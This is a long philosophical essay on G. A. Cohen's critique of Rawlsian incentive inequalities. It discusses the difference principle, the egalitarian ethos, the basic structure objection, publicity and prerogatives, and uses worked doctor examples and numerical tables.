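His objection also no longer applies if high earners say that they deserve their pay or are entitled to it. Cohen rejects those claims but does not try to refute them in the lectures, and Rawls's defence of incentives does not rely on them. Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher who had raised a similar puzzle about Rawls in the 1970s, draws the opposite conclusion from it. In *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality*, Narveson (2012) agrees that self-interest cannot justify what would otherwise be an injustice, so a productive person who holds out for more pay is either acting unjustly or exercising a right to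 bargain over her own labour. Narveson thinks she has that right, and that Rawls's principle of equal liberty, taken at face value, already implies it. The interpersonal test therefore shows only that high pay is hard to defend without appealing to desert or entitlement. Someone who has given up both ideas must either accept Cohen's conclusion or take one of them back.

Cohen leaves returns on capital aside, so his argument fits a surgeon's salary better than a company founder's fortune, which may be mostly shares. Others could also ask someone who invests less after a tax rise to justify that choice, but Cohen does not say what would count as a good answer.

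### The strict and lax readings

The difference principle permits only inequalities that are necessary to benefit the worst off, and Cohen noticed that "necessary" could mean two things. On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would need it whatever people chose to do. On the lax reading, it is also necessary if the worst off need it only because talented people intend to work less without it.

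Cohen illustrates the difference with a doctor who accepts the difference principle, wants to act justly and could get a hospital post at £40,000 a year. She believes that about £15,000 would cover what she strictly needs to do the job and compensate her for its special burdens. On the lax reading, she can take the £40,000, pay her taxes and leave redistribution to the government. On the strict reading, she should offer to work for £15,000, which would free £25,000 for other people. Cohen argues that only the strict reading fits someone who wholeheartedly accepts the principle, because it is hard to see how she could think justice forbids inequalities that hurt the poor and still insist on one.

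Cohen argues that Rawls should agree, based on how Rawls describes a just society. Its citizens act from the principles of justice in their daily lives, and share a kind of fraternity: they do not want greater advantages unless the less well off benefit too. Cohen tests this idea on two brothers in New York whose levels of benefit are 6 and 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. If fraternity requires only that the poorer brother gain something, the richer one can propose Chicago. If it requires that the richer brother's gains not keep the other below what he could have, they should go to Boston, and if they can also share what they have there, they end up equal. Maximin supports the more demanding interpretation.

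The doctor might reply that morality allows her to give some weight to her own interests. Cohen agrees that it may, but denies that this permission would match the lax reading. A government applying that reading sets her tax at whatever rate most helps the poor, which could take more or less from her than a fair compromise with self-interest would. Rawls's defenders also argue that the difference principle was meant for institutions, not for salary negotiations.

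Tax law alone cannot satisfy the strict reading, which requires a shared egalitarian outlook that Cohen calls an ethos. People who shared this ethos would have absorbed standards about what pay it is reasonable to ask for. They would mostly follow those standards without reflection, so they would not have to think about the poor whenever they discussed their pay.

Cohen would keep incentives in a society without that ethos. If the poor depended on them, abolishing them would be reckless, just as refusing to pay a ransom can be. In such a society, the lax principle is a sound rule for limiting the damage from other people's injustice. Cohen compares himself to the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin, who told the better-off peasants to enrich themselves without thinking that justice required it.

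### The Pareto argument for inequality

A follower of Rawls might try to avoid questions about motive by using the Pareto argument, which the political philosopher Brian Barry also reconstructed from *A Theory of Justice*. In the earlier example, the argument's first stage starts from equal shares in A because talent is a matter of luck, and its second stage moves to B because both people gain.

Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, replied that the second stage gives a reason to leave A but not to choose B. Both people also gain from a move to C, where they share equally. The Pareto principle cannot rank B against C, because the talented person does better in B and the untalented person does better in C. But the first stage supports C, because the gap in B is due only to luck in talent.

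Anyone who accepts both stages should therefore ask why C is unavailable. Technology cannot be the reason, because the talented person does the same work in B. Unless high pay affects what she is able to do, C is unavailable because she would refuse to work that hard for an equal share. Her refusal matters only because few people can do what she does. So a defender of B would let luck in talent determine shares at the second stage, after rejecting it as a basis for unequal shares at the first. Cohen allows a few inequalities that benefit everyone and do not depend on anyone's will, but thinks this exception permits much less inequality than Rawls and Barry supposed.

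The reply works only if we count the burden of work. If C meant equal pay for much harder work, the talented person would be worse off than the other, and C would not be equal. The figures here avoid the problem because they measure overall well-being. Rawls compared people by their primary goods, all-purpose means such as income and opportunities, and left the burden of work off the list. He later considered adding leisure but never committed himself. Cohen suspected that Rawls faced conflicting requirements, because the burdens of work are plainly part of what a society distributes but their size is hard to check.

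Fisher and McClennen deny that the Pareto argument is inconsistent. In their view, the first stage sets equality as the starting point, and the second concerns what rational people would agree to from there. Agreeing to move away from equality does not contradict the reasons for starting with it. That may be right, but it does not explain why the parties should agree on B when C is possible. Fisher and McClennen also rule out bargains that reflect each side's power to threaten the other, which makes B harder to defend if the talented person gets it by refusing to work on equal terms.

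The first stage also has a weakness. Bertram (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, repeats a doubt raised by the philosopher Susan Hurley. Even if the causes of inequality are arbitrary, it does not follow that equality is the just alternative, since an equal starting point may be just as arbitrary. Egalitarians need a positive argument for equality. Cohen's reply to Barry does not give one, so it works only against people who already accept equality as the starting point.

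In the 1991 lectures Cohen said that he accepted the difference principle and objected to the way Rawlsians used it. By *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he rejected it as a basic principle of justice. *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (Bertram 2009) calls this rejection the "key shock" of that chapter. If luck in talent makes an inequality unjust, it stays unjust even when everyone gains from it. A society may still have good reason to allow it, but that reason is people's welfare, not justice. The difference principle then becomes what Cohen calls a rule of regulation, which a society adopts for its effects.

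Cohen's change of view creates a problem for his earlier objection. Johannsen argues that if the difference principle is only a rule of regulation, Rawls is not being inconsistent when he declines to extend it to personal choices. One can support a speed limit because of its effects without thinking it expresses a value to live by. But Johannsen also argues that whatever principle of justice is truly fundamental does apply to personal choices. For the later Cohen that principle is a form of equality, so it still applies to the doctor's choices. However, he now has to persuade her to accept equality first, whereas his earlier argument started from a principle she already held.

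### How far the objection reaches prioritarianism

Cohen aimed his argument at Rawls, but the socialists he speaks for in the lectures are close to prioritarians in that they object to hard lives and have no strong opinion about inequality between millionaires and billionaires. Cohen also conceded that absolute priority for the worst off looks more "fanatical" when the worst off are not very badly off. Prioritarians do not have to defend absolute priority, because they never give it to anyone.

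Cohen's point about the word "necessary" does not directly apply to prioritarians, because a prioritarian formula ranks outcomes and does not mention incentives. It ranks C above B regardless of why C is unavailable. The ranking also does not settle what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* points out that one can accept the ranking without believing that the right choice is always the one with the best outcome. A talented prioritarian could therefore agree that C is better than B and deny that she has a duty to bring it about.

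She could hardly deny that she has some reason to work for less. On her own view, benefits to worse-off people matter more than equal benefits to her, and she can provide them by working for less. If she tells the untalented person that society should accept B because C is unavailable, he can ask why she makes it unavailable, as in the interpersonal test. Unlike a believer in maximin, she can sometimes reply by appealing only to their shared principle, saying that she would lose more by working for less than he would gain, even after giving his gain its extra weight.

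Whether that reply is true depends on how much she loses for each unit he gains. Suppose they are at B, where she has 20 units of well-being and he has 12, and she loses some fixed number of units for each one he gains. The table shows the outcome that each principle ranks highest, with her well-being first and his second.

| Her cost per unit he gains | Square roots | Logarithms | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
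| 0.8 | 13.2 and 20.6 | 14.8 and 18.5 | 16.4 and 16.4 |
| 1 | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| 1.2 | 18.8 and 13.0 | 17.2 and 14.3 | 15.6 and 15.6 |
| 1.5 | 20 and 12 | 19.0 and 12.7 | 15.2 and 15.2 |

If the talented person loses one unit for each unit the worse-off person gains, all three principles favour complete equality, and she has as much reason to give up her extra reward if she is a moderate prioritarian as if she accepts maximin. If she loses more than he gains, moderate priority requires less of her than maximin does. At B, the square-root formula gives a unit for him about 1.3 times the weight of a unit for her, so if she loses 1.5 units for each unit he gains, she has no reason under that formula to give up anything. Under maximin, she should give up 4.8 units so that he can gain 3.2.

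When she loses less by helping than he gains, the order reverses. Under maximin, she should stop at equality, because beyond that point she would be the worst-off person. Under the prioritarian formulas, she should continue until she is worse off than he is, and the weaker the priority, the further she should go. The same feature of prioritarianism left able people worse off than others in Mirrlees's model when the government could tax ability. Cohen's allowance for special burdens would protect her, but it comes from a concern with equality, which the prioritarian sum leaves out.

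The fixed rates are a simplification, since each further sacrifice normally hurts more than the last, but they suggest where the objection has most force against prioritarians. A pound usually does less for a well-paid doctor than for a poor patient, so the prioritarian case against her high salary is strong if she would do the same work for less money. The case is weaker if she would have to work herself to exhaustion or spend her life in a job she hates, because those losses can be larger than the gains to other people. But if an extra hour would tire a surgeon only slightly and save someone's sight, even a utilitarian would find a reason for her to work it.

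Prioritarianism also fits individual decisions more easily than maximin does. If a million people are equally badly off and the doctor's £25,000 helps ten of them, the lowest level of well-being in society does not change, so by maximin's standard nothing has improved. The prioritarian sum goes up with every person she helps. Cohen answers a similar worry by saying that the question is how talented people in general would behave in a just society, where their combined restraint would make a large difference. Prioritarianism does not need this answer, because the doctor's help counts as an improvement whatever other talented people do.

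Knowing how much to give up is harder. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2009), asks how many underpaid hours a bricklayer owes to people worse off than he is. Someone who finishes a task in five minutes may find it exhausting, and a colleague who always complains about the work may enjoy complaining. Bertram responded that such difficulties are secondary to the question of what justice is. But they matter to a bricklayer who wants to follow an egalitarian ethos, and prioritarianism makes his problem worse. Under maximin he needs to know whether he is still better off than the people he could help, and whether his work helps them. As a prioritarian he also has to estimate his loss and their gain, and decide how much extra weight to give their gain.

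## The Rawlsian defence that justice governs public rules

A follower of Rawls can answer Cohen that citizens should use the difference principle to decide which institutions to build and maintain. Once they have good ones, a doctor who obeys the law, pays her taxes and accepts the best salary on offer has done all that distributive justice requires of her, even if her motive is greed. Cohen called this the basic structure objection.

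### Why institutions might come first

Rawls called the basic structure the primary subject of justice because its effects on people's lives are profound and begin at birth. A cleaner's child and a barrister's child start with different prospects because of how their society arranges schools, inheritance and wages. These arrangements also influence what each child hopes for. Neither child chose their starting point, and no single adult could change it by behaving well.

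Rawls also argued for a division of labour between institutions and individuals. Many separate deals, each of them fair, can add up to an unfair result over several generations, as wealth and bargaining power become concentrated among fewer people. A nurse who sells her house to the highest bidder cannot foresee how that sale will combine with millions of others. A government can observe the overall result and correct it through taxes and inheritance law, which leaves the nurse free to pursue her own aims.

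Another reason for applying justice to public rules is that free citizens will continue to disagree about religion and what makes a life worthwhile. A monk, a violinist and a software engineer can all obey the same tax law, but they would find it much harder to agree on how far each should have chosen a career for the sake of the poor, because the answer depends partly on what they think prayer, music and software are worth. A review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises this point against Cohen, who seems sympathetic to the Marxist idea that the state could wither away if people lived by the right principles. Even people who agreed about property in general would sometimes disagree in good faith about who owns what, and they would need an authority to settle it.

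The division of labour is least convincing in the case Cohen raised. It assumes that institutions can correct the results of what individuals do, but in the two-person tax model no income tax could fully make up for the able person's unwillingness to keep working hard for an equal share.

Rawls's own claim was also more modest than the basic structure objection. He wrote that there is no reason to assume in advance that principles suited to the basic structure hold for everything else, including the informal customs of everyday life. So, as the reviewer points out, it is not obvious that Rawls would call it perfectly just to exploit a rare talent for extra income. His answer would depend on principles for individual conduct that he did not work out.

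### Cohen's dilemma

In *Where the Action Is* (1997), Cohen asked what the basic structure includes, and argued that the objection fails on either of two answers.

If the basic structure includes only coercive law, it excludes social customs. Two countries might have identical laws on marriage, schooling and employment, while in one of them families expect daughters to leave school early and wives to do all the housework. Those expectations can shape a girl's prospects as deeply as a tax code does. If we judge institutions because their effects are profound, judging the tax code while ignoring the custom is arbitrary. Rawls himself listed the family among the major institutions of society.

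The alternative is that the basic structure includes custom. In Johannsen's summary of the argument, informal institutions consist of repeated personal choices and would vanish if people stopped making them. A law against theft, by contrast, stays in force when a thief breaks it. Cohen concluded that anyone who judges a custom must also judge the choices that make it up. If husbands' choices are to be judged, he saw no reason to exempt those of highly paid people, whose shared expectations about pay also affect everyone else.

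A Rawlsian could limit justice to coercive law for another reason, for example because a state owes a special justification to the people it forces to obey. That would explain why law has to meet its own standard, but it would not show that only enforced inequalities can be unjust, so the first half of the dilemma is hard to answer.

The second half moves too quickly from customs to individual acts. A language consists of what its speakers say, but it can be hard to learn even though no single sentence makes it so. Similarly, a custom can be unjust even if a particular couple who follow it do nothing wrong, perhaps because the arrangement suits them both. A Rawlsian could therefore count custom as part of the basic structure and treat each person's duties as a further question. But she could hardly answer that individuals have no duties here, since customs change only when people act differently.

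Schouten, in *Liberalism, Culture, And The Subject Matter Of Justice*, defends a focus on political institutions against both Cohen and the feminist philosopher Sally Haslanger. On this view, principles of justice apply to individual conduct only indirectly: people must comply with just institutions and support them, or help to bring them about. A liberal who holds this view can still condemn a custom as sexist, even if, strictly speaking, only political institutions can be unjust. Such a liberal must also care about customs because they influence how people vote, and therefore what institutions a democracy has. This removes much of the practical disagreement about the family, but it does not settle the case of the doctor, who can vote for the right taxes and still hold out for £40,000.

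### Publicity and the two doctors

Andrew Williams offered a way past the dilemma in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). Rawls had described the basic structure as a public system of rules, and Williams used publicity instead of coercion to decide what belongs to it. People must be able to know that a rule applies to them, what it requires and how far others comply. Some customs meet this standard. If everyone in a village knows that the eldest son inherits the farm, the village has a public rule even if no court enforces it. Williams argued that Cohen's egalitarian ethos does not meet the standard, because people would need information about one another that they cannot get.

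Imagine two doctors, Shah and Lewis, who work the same hours and both ask for £40,000 to take the kind of hospital post Cohen describes. Shah finds the work frightening and sleeps badly after difficult shifts, so even on £40,000 she is no better off overall than most people. Lewis enjoys the work, would do it for £15,000 and wants the rest for a larger house. Under Cohen's ethos, Shah may take the full £40,000 because it compensates her for a special burden, while Lewis should ask for only £15,000.

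Both doctors can know that the ethos applies to them, but it is harder to know what it requires. Shah has to compare her bad nights with the burdens of cleaners and miners, and decide how far she may favour her own interests, if morality lets her favour them at all. Their colleagues cannot tell whether either doctor complies, because the two payslips are identical and Lewis can always say that she sleeps badly too. With an income tax, both doctors can look up what they owe on £40,000, and the tax office does not need to know how they feel about their work to check that they have paid.

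In practice the contrast is less sharp. People hide income from the tax office, and courts sometimes have to judge motives, for example to decide whether an employer rejected someone because of her race. It is also hard to check whether a society satisfies the difference principle. Citizens can look up the top tax rate, but they can't tell whether it does the most for the worst off without knowing how strongly top earners respond to it. Rawls acknowledged in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that it is much easier to tell whether a society protects basic liberties than whether it meets the principles for economic inequality.

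Williams could reply that publicity is a condition on the rules people follow, not on the principle they use to choose those rules. The distinction is reasonable, but Cohen can use it too, because people could choose pay norms that are easy to check by using a principle that is hard to check.

Cohen replied that justice need not be checkable. An employer who secretly turns away black applicants treats them unjustly even if nobody could find out. On Cohen's later view, publicity is a desirable feature of rules of regulation and has no bearing on what justice is. He also recalled wartime Britain, where people believed they should do their bit. Nobody could say exactly how much that was, or be sure that a neighbour was doing it, but the idea still guided them. The example shows that a vague standard can influence conduct, but it is weaker evidence that an ethos can work without public rules,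 because wartime Britain also had rationing and conscription.

In *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008), Lippert-Rasmussen objects to Williams. He doubts that Rawls accepted a publicity requirement strong enough to rule out Cohen's interpretation of the difference principle, and finds it hard to see how Rawls's reasons for valuing publicity could support one. He also argues that some versions of the difference principle forbid incentive inequalities and still satisfy a more modest publicity requirement. But he considers extending the ethos from work to shopping, which would make Williams's worry more serious. What people buy also affects the worst off, at least when many people buy the same things, so a conscientious person would need to know a great deal about distant workers and suppliers.

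Another answer is to restate the ethos as a set of precise norms. *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos* (Casal 2013) argues that Cohen's version threatens people's freedom to choose their work, but Casal has also argued that Williams's objection does not apply to every version. Suppose the doctors' professional association announces that nobody should ask for more than £20,000, plus £5,000 for working nights. No law enforces this, but anyone can see that a doctor who holds out for £40,000 is breaking the norm. If Shah and Lewis both work nights, each gets £25,000, which is £15,000 less than Cohen's ethos would allow Shah and £10,000 more than it would allow Lewis. An income tax is inexact in a similar way because it cannot separate effort from ability.

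People would keep to the doctors' norm voluntarily, as Cohen wanted, and could see who complied, as Williams required. A Rawlsian could therefore accept the norm as part of the basic structure. Cohen would still think that Lewis has a reason to ask for less than the norm allows, but in practice he would have most of what he wanted. So Williams's argument defeats an ethos that leaves each person to work out privately what she may earn, but not one that includes definite standards of pay.

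### Duties that depend on other people

Shah may accept the norm and still wonder why she should follow it if most of her colleagues do not. Andrew Lister builds a partial defence of the basic structure objection on this thought in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019). He argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part. Reciprocity helps keep cooperation stable, since people who feel exploited tend to stop cooperating, but Lister argues that it is also part of what justice is if social justice concerns how members of a society relate to one another. On that view, someone who stops making sacrifices that her equals refuse to make has not wronged them.

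Not all duties work this way. Lister argues that some remain binding because people owe them to third parties as well as to the person they mainly concern. If one household stops paying for the upkeep of a private road, its neighbours may stop clearing snow from its drive, but they must not leave a hole that could injure a passing cyclist. Lister also accepts that some kinds of exploitation may be wrong whatever other people do, but he does not think that talented people who accept market wages exploit anyone in this way.

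The reciprocity condition gives publicity a smaller but more defensible role. If Lewis has a duty to ask for less only when other doctors do the same, she needs some way to find out whether they do. If nobody can check whether others follow an ethos, it might not bind anyone, even if Cohen is right that justice in general need not be checkable.

A lone sacrifice still does good, so the condition cannot be justified by calling such a sacrifice pointless. If Lewis alone gives up £25,000, the money helps whoever receives it at least as much as it would if every doctor gave up the same amount, and for a prioritarian it may matter more. If the prioritarian sum adds up the square roots of people's well-being, an extra unit adds 0.24 when the recipient has 4 units and 0.16 when the recipient has 9. Lewis's sacrifice therefore counts for more when others have given nothing and the recipient is still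 poor. A prioritarian who wants to excuse her has to appeal to something besides this sum, such as fairness between her and her colleagues.

Poor people might also object that the behaviour of other doctors is not their fault. If Lewis owes restraint to cleaners who do their own jobs properly, it is unclear why another doctor's greed should cancel what she owes them. Lister's condition is easier to accept if Lewis's duty is to do her share in a common scheme. But then every doctor could refuse to go first because the others had not started, and the scheme would never begin. Rawls's theory partly remedies this with a natural duty to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, as long as doing so is not too burdensome. Lewis would have to vote for the pay norm at her association's meeting, and keep to it once enough of her colleagues did.

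Rawls also called the difference principle a principle of mutual benefit. Mutual benefit rules out making talented people work harder for nothing, but it does not entitle them to the larger share they get in outcome B of the earlier example. They already gain in outcome C, where they work hard for an equal share.

### Institutions that change what people ask for

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen defended Rawls differently in *Taking People as They Are?* (2001). He argued that institutions help to form a society's ethos, including people's views about what pay it is reasonable to ask for. A Rawlsian evaluating institutions therefore has to consider what kind of people they tend to produce, as well as how people with their present attitudes would respond to them.

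Suppose that B, where the worst off have 12, is the best a government can do while doctors want what they want now, but that free medical training and national pay agreements would gradually lead doctors to expect less, so that after twenty years the worst off would have 14. The institutions that keep the society at B fail the difference principle over the long run, because other institutions would do more for the worst off. A Rawlsian can say so without applying the principle to any doctor's salary. This also makes the lax reading less permissive, because a government cannot treat intentions as fixed if its own laws help to produce them.

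It is uncertain how much difference institutions can make. G. A. Cohen noted that in 1988 top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. He thought that a more egalitarian ethos had kept West German industry productive with smaller rewards for executives. But West Germany also had industry-wide wage bargaining and put workers' representatives on the boards of large companies. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the ethos from those of the institutions, which may have helped to create that ethos.

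Haslanger uses American schools to show the limits of law. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. Courts later ordered districts to desegregate, but segregation and racial gaps in achievement persist. Haslanger thinks culture affected how people responded to the policy. Schouten answers that one failed reform does not show that state action in general is powerless, especially if the reform was flawed or other public policies worked against it. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how long better policies would take to change people's attitudes.

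### What a Rawlsian has to concede

Some differences in ethos would probably remain under any laws a free society could accept. Two societies could have the same institutions, the best available in both, while doctors in one ask for less pay, so that its worst off have 14 instead of 12. G. A. Cohen would call that society more just. A Rawlsian who applies justice only to institutions has to say the two societies are equally just, and that the one with 14 is better in some other way, perhaps because its doctors are more generous. This position is consistent but uncomfortable for someone who thinks nobody deserves their talents, since the worst off in the other society have less only because of how talented people use theirs.

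Rawls's own writing also gives some reason to criticise hard bargaining. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's denial that "To persons according to their threat advantage" can be the basis of political justice. Rawls counted native endowments among the sources of that advantage. He was discussing how people should agree on principles, so the passage does not directly condemn a doctor who negotiates her salary. But if Lewis can get £40,000 only because few people could replace her, her pay reflects an advantage that Rawls wanted to exclude from the agreement that justifies her society's institutions.

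The most defensible form of the Rawlsian position therefore applies distributive justice both to law and to informal norms that are definite enough for people to see who follows them. People have a duty to help establish such norms and to follow them when enough others do, but they do not each have to work out a fair salary alone. Shah and Lewis could not then claim that justice allows them whatever the market will pay. If their profession could adopt a pay norm that would benefit the worst off, and its members voted it down because they wanted the money, a Rawlsian of this kind would have to agree with Cohen that the resulting inequality was unjust.

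## How far a just person may pursue personal aims

A pay norm like the doctors' £20,000 limit has to leave people some room to live their own lives. Cohen accepted that people may pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, even when badly off people lose by it. Philosophers call this permission a personal prerogative, an idea that comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), which argued that people may, within limits, give their own interests more weight than other people's.

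Cohen thought this permission to favour oneself to a reasonable extent was too modest to justify the contrast between luxury and want in the Britain of his day. It limits what a person may charge for her labour, whereas owning her labour outright would let her charge whatever people will pay. He admitted that this reply would not defeat the case for incentives in a society that followed Rawls's principles, because the gaps there would be smaller. Several critics think this concession weakens his argument much more than he acknowledged.

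### Paul and his brother

In *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, Estlund (1998) agreed with Cohen that people in a just society would care about the worst off in their everyday choices, and that plain greed is incompatible with justice. But he argued that conscientious people would still ask for unequal pay, because anyone who allows people to act from self-interest must also allow them to act from better motives.

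One of these is affection. If someone may turn down socially useful work for his own sake, it would be odd to forbid him to do so for a brother or a friend. Some moral duties also outweigh the claims of the worst off. A man who carelessly drives over a rich neighbour's prize garden ought to spend his free time repairing it, even if he could use that time to write free educational software. Finally, people have aims that matter morally without being duties, such as keeping a village choir going. Estlund thought that if self-interest can sometimes prevail over the needs of the poor, Cohen could hardly deny that these aims can too.

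Estlund's main case combines several of these motives. Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a small restaurant, which he enjoys. His brother Peter keeps house for them both and finds the work burdensome. Paul has always dreamed of being a doctor in a poor area, and would happily do it for $30,000 if he had only himself to consider. But Peter wants to be a musician, and he could do that while still running the household only if Paul earned $100,000. Paul thinks it would be unfair to move to an even better job while Peter gives up his hopes, so he will not become a doctor for less than that.

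In another version Paul has a wife, Pauline, who works as an accountant and wants to design children's clothes. Because Cohen had criticised Rawlsians for neglecting justice within the family, he could not comfortably tell Pauline to keep her job so that her husband could follow his calling for little extra pay.

These cases show that a decent motive can lead to inequality, but it is less clear that the motive makes the inequality fair. A cleaner may love her brother as much as Paul loves Peter, and her brother may be just as musical, but she cannot hold out for $100,000 because an employer could easily replace her. Everyone has the same permission to favour a brother, but only people with scarce talents can use it to get higher pay. An egalitarian who objects when luck in talent makes one person richer has the same reason to object when that luck also benefits the person's family.

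Estlund answers that justice places its full demands on institutions, which should satisfy Rawls's principles given how people may permissibly behave. He thinks individuals do not always have to do whatever would most help the worst off. Cohen later wrote that he would accept at least some of Estlund's criticism, but he called the resulting position "a kind of halfway house" between Rawls's view and his own.

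### How much inequality could follow

In Estlund's shorter examples, Mary wants extra pay to send her children to college, Carl wants it so that his ageing mother can stay in her own home with paid care, Larry wants it for an expensive artistic hobby, and Sara wants it to visit a distant friend as often as the friend visits her. Estlund does not say which of them asks for too much. The only limit he sets is the inequality that pure selfishness would produce, which he assumes such motives could not exceed. He thinks reasonable people may disagree about everything below that limit.

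One can narrow the range a little. Mary and Carl need the money only where families have to pay for college and care themselves, so a government that provided both would remove their reasons, though not Larry's or Sara's. Estlund's motives also explain a professional's extra pay much better than a top executive's. In the figures Cohen used for 1988, top American executives earned 17.5 times as much as production workers, which would be $525,000 if a worker earned $30,000. It is hard to imagine a need of Peter's that would lead Paul to ask for that much.

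Estlund concluded that the difference principle is not very egalitarian once people have these permissions. He looked for a tighter limit on inequality in Rawls's principle of equal basic liberties, which requires citizens to have roughly equal political influence. The owner of a television station can crowd out poorer citizens in public debate, so justice might forbid some large fortunes even if they made the poor richer.

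Paul might also receive the $100,000 without asking for it. Harrison Frye argued in *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) that Cohen overlooked the difference between incentives that talented people demand and those that others offer them. On Frye's view, only the demands conflict with community. If Paul's future patients know about Peter and offer the higher salary because they want both brothers to do well, Paul does not resemble a kidnapper. But patients may also make the offer because they expect him to stay at the restaurant otherwise. They can then still ask why he will not come for less, and whether he has a good answer depends on Peter's needs, even if the patients proposed the salary.

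### Freedom to choose an occupation

Other critics defend unequal pay without relying on motives as good as Paul's. In *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, Lang (2016) discusses Cohen's example of Sarah, who can be a doctor or a gardener in a society where an equal salary would be £20,000. She would most like to be a doctor for £50,000, then a gardener for £20,000, and lastly a doctor for £20,000, though even then she would have a decent life. She would do far more good as a doctor. If she gardens, the community loses a doctor, and if she gets £50,000, her pay is unequal. If she has to be a doctor for £20,000, she seems to lose her freedom of occupation.

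Cohen answered that a moral duty is different from legal compulsion. No law would stop Sarah from gardening, and if she became a doctor because she thought she should, she would be acting freely. *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, gives the example of someone who believes in helping old ladies across the road, whose freedom is not restricted when an old lady needs help. Cohen also argued that if the moral ban on murder restricts our freedom, then restrictions of that kind are nothing to complain about. If it does not, then a moral ban on inequality need not restrict our freedom either.

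Lang replies that the same argument would protect a moral rule against sex before marriage. People who reject that rule often do so because it intrudes too far on personal freedom, and telling them that morality also forbids murder would not answer their objection. Similarly, the importance of choosing one's own work may be a reason to doubt that Sarah has a duty to be a doctor. Cohen's distinction shows that such a duty would not coerce her, but he still has to show that she has the duty.

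Casal draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz to argue that Cohen's ethos threatens Sarah's autonomy even though it leaves her legally free. For Raz, an autonomous person needs several good options, and Sarah has only one acceptable job if it would be wrong for her to garden. Mackay (2015) argues in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice* that people like Sarah can justify a wide range of incentive inequalities to their fellow citizens, as the interpersonal test requires. In Mackay's view, they have a right to choose their occupation, and justice permits them to base that choice on many different values and preferences.

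If Sarah does nothing wrong by gardening, it is hard to object to paying her the higher salary of £50,000 to be a doctor, since she and the community would both prefer that to losing her as a doctor. This holds even though a right to be a gardener does not obviously include a right to that salary. To condemn the £50,000, Cohen has to say that Sarah ought not to garden either. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that egalitarians like Cohen are committed to this, because on their view talented people owe it to those who are worse off to take jobs that benefit society.

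Cohen's view is less harsh than it sounds. Tyssedal points out that Cohen counts job satisfaction among the things people should have equally, and concludes that the objection from freedom fails from the outset. If Sarah hated medicine, equality would justify paying her more or excusing her from the job. This protects people from miserable work, but not from work they merely like less. Sarah would be no worse off than other people as a doctor, so it does not protect her.

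Casal's own solution is to revise the ethos to protect everyone's choice of work. Under the revised ethos, people may have to give up a job they prefer so that others also have some choice of occupation, but not merely so that others can consume more. Sarah might have to work in a town where untreated illness keeps people from choosing their own work, but she would not have to take a job merely to raise the spending of people who already live well.

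Lang reports that Cohen gave four reasons why the government should not force Sarah to be a doctor, even if she has a duty to be one. People would hide their talents, planners would lack the information they needed, workers would act from fear instead of a sense of justice, and officials would have to find out what pleases and bores each person. Lang answers that Sarah could still work from conviction even if the law required her to do the job. Fabre finds Cohen's arguments against forced labour especially weak because Cohen accepts that governments may force people to pay tax.

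Otsuka (2008) thinks in *Freedom of occupational choice* that a right of self-ownership explains the wrong of conscription better than the prying does. Cohen could not easily use that explanation, because he thought that full ownership of one's labour includes the right to charge whatever one likes for it. He would need a weaker right that rules out conscription without guaranteeing the market wage.

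### A limited prerogative and a limited premium

Some critics infer that once Cohen allows any extra pay, he has no natural way to limit it. Thomas argues in *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (2005) that Cohen can resist this conclusion, because a limited permission to favour oneself justifies only limited extra pay.

Joshua Cohen's example, which Thomas also discusses, is a doctor who could practise medicine for a median wage of $30,000 and live at least as well as everyone else. She would rather write fiction, so she refuses to practise for less than $100,000. Suppose that any money she does not take goes to people who live on $20,000, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so that it does three times as much good for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $60,000. Suppose also that her prerogative lets her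 count her own interests three times as heavily as other people's.

She may then keep each extra dollar until her salary reaches $60,000. Above that level, a dollar does more than three times as much good for the people on $20,000 as for her, so the extra weight on her own interests cannot justify keeping it. The prerogative justifies $30,000 of her $70,000 premium, and she needs another argument for the remaining $40,000. The table shows how much of the premium it justifies under different assumptions.

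| Weight on her own interests | Others live on $10,000 | Others live on $15,000 | Others live on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $45,000 | $70,000 |

She might reply that she will write novels instead, but the prerogative limits that choice too. Practising for $60,000 instead of writing is as bad for her as a pay cut from $100,000 to $60,000, since she would be equally happy writing or practising for $100,000. With triple weight, this loss counts for as much as about $31,000 shared among many people on $20,000. If her work is worth more than that to them after they have paid her, she ought to take the job.

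Paul's case is harder to divide because only $100,000 would allow Peter to become a musician. Paying $60,000 would not meet even part of Paul's reason for holding out. An egalitarian has to accept the whole premium, reject it, or find a cheaper way to help Peter, such as a grant for his training.

Thomas develops a similar defence on Cohen's behalf, in which a well-off person's claim to extra pay weakens as the gap between her and the worst off grows, but he ultimately rejects it. He argues that discretion on a sliding scale is not really discretion, and that people who must constantly keep in mind their distance from the worst off still live under a subtler form of an excessively strict morality.

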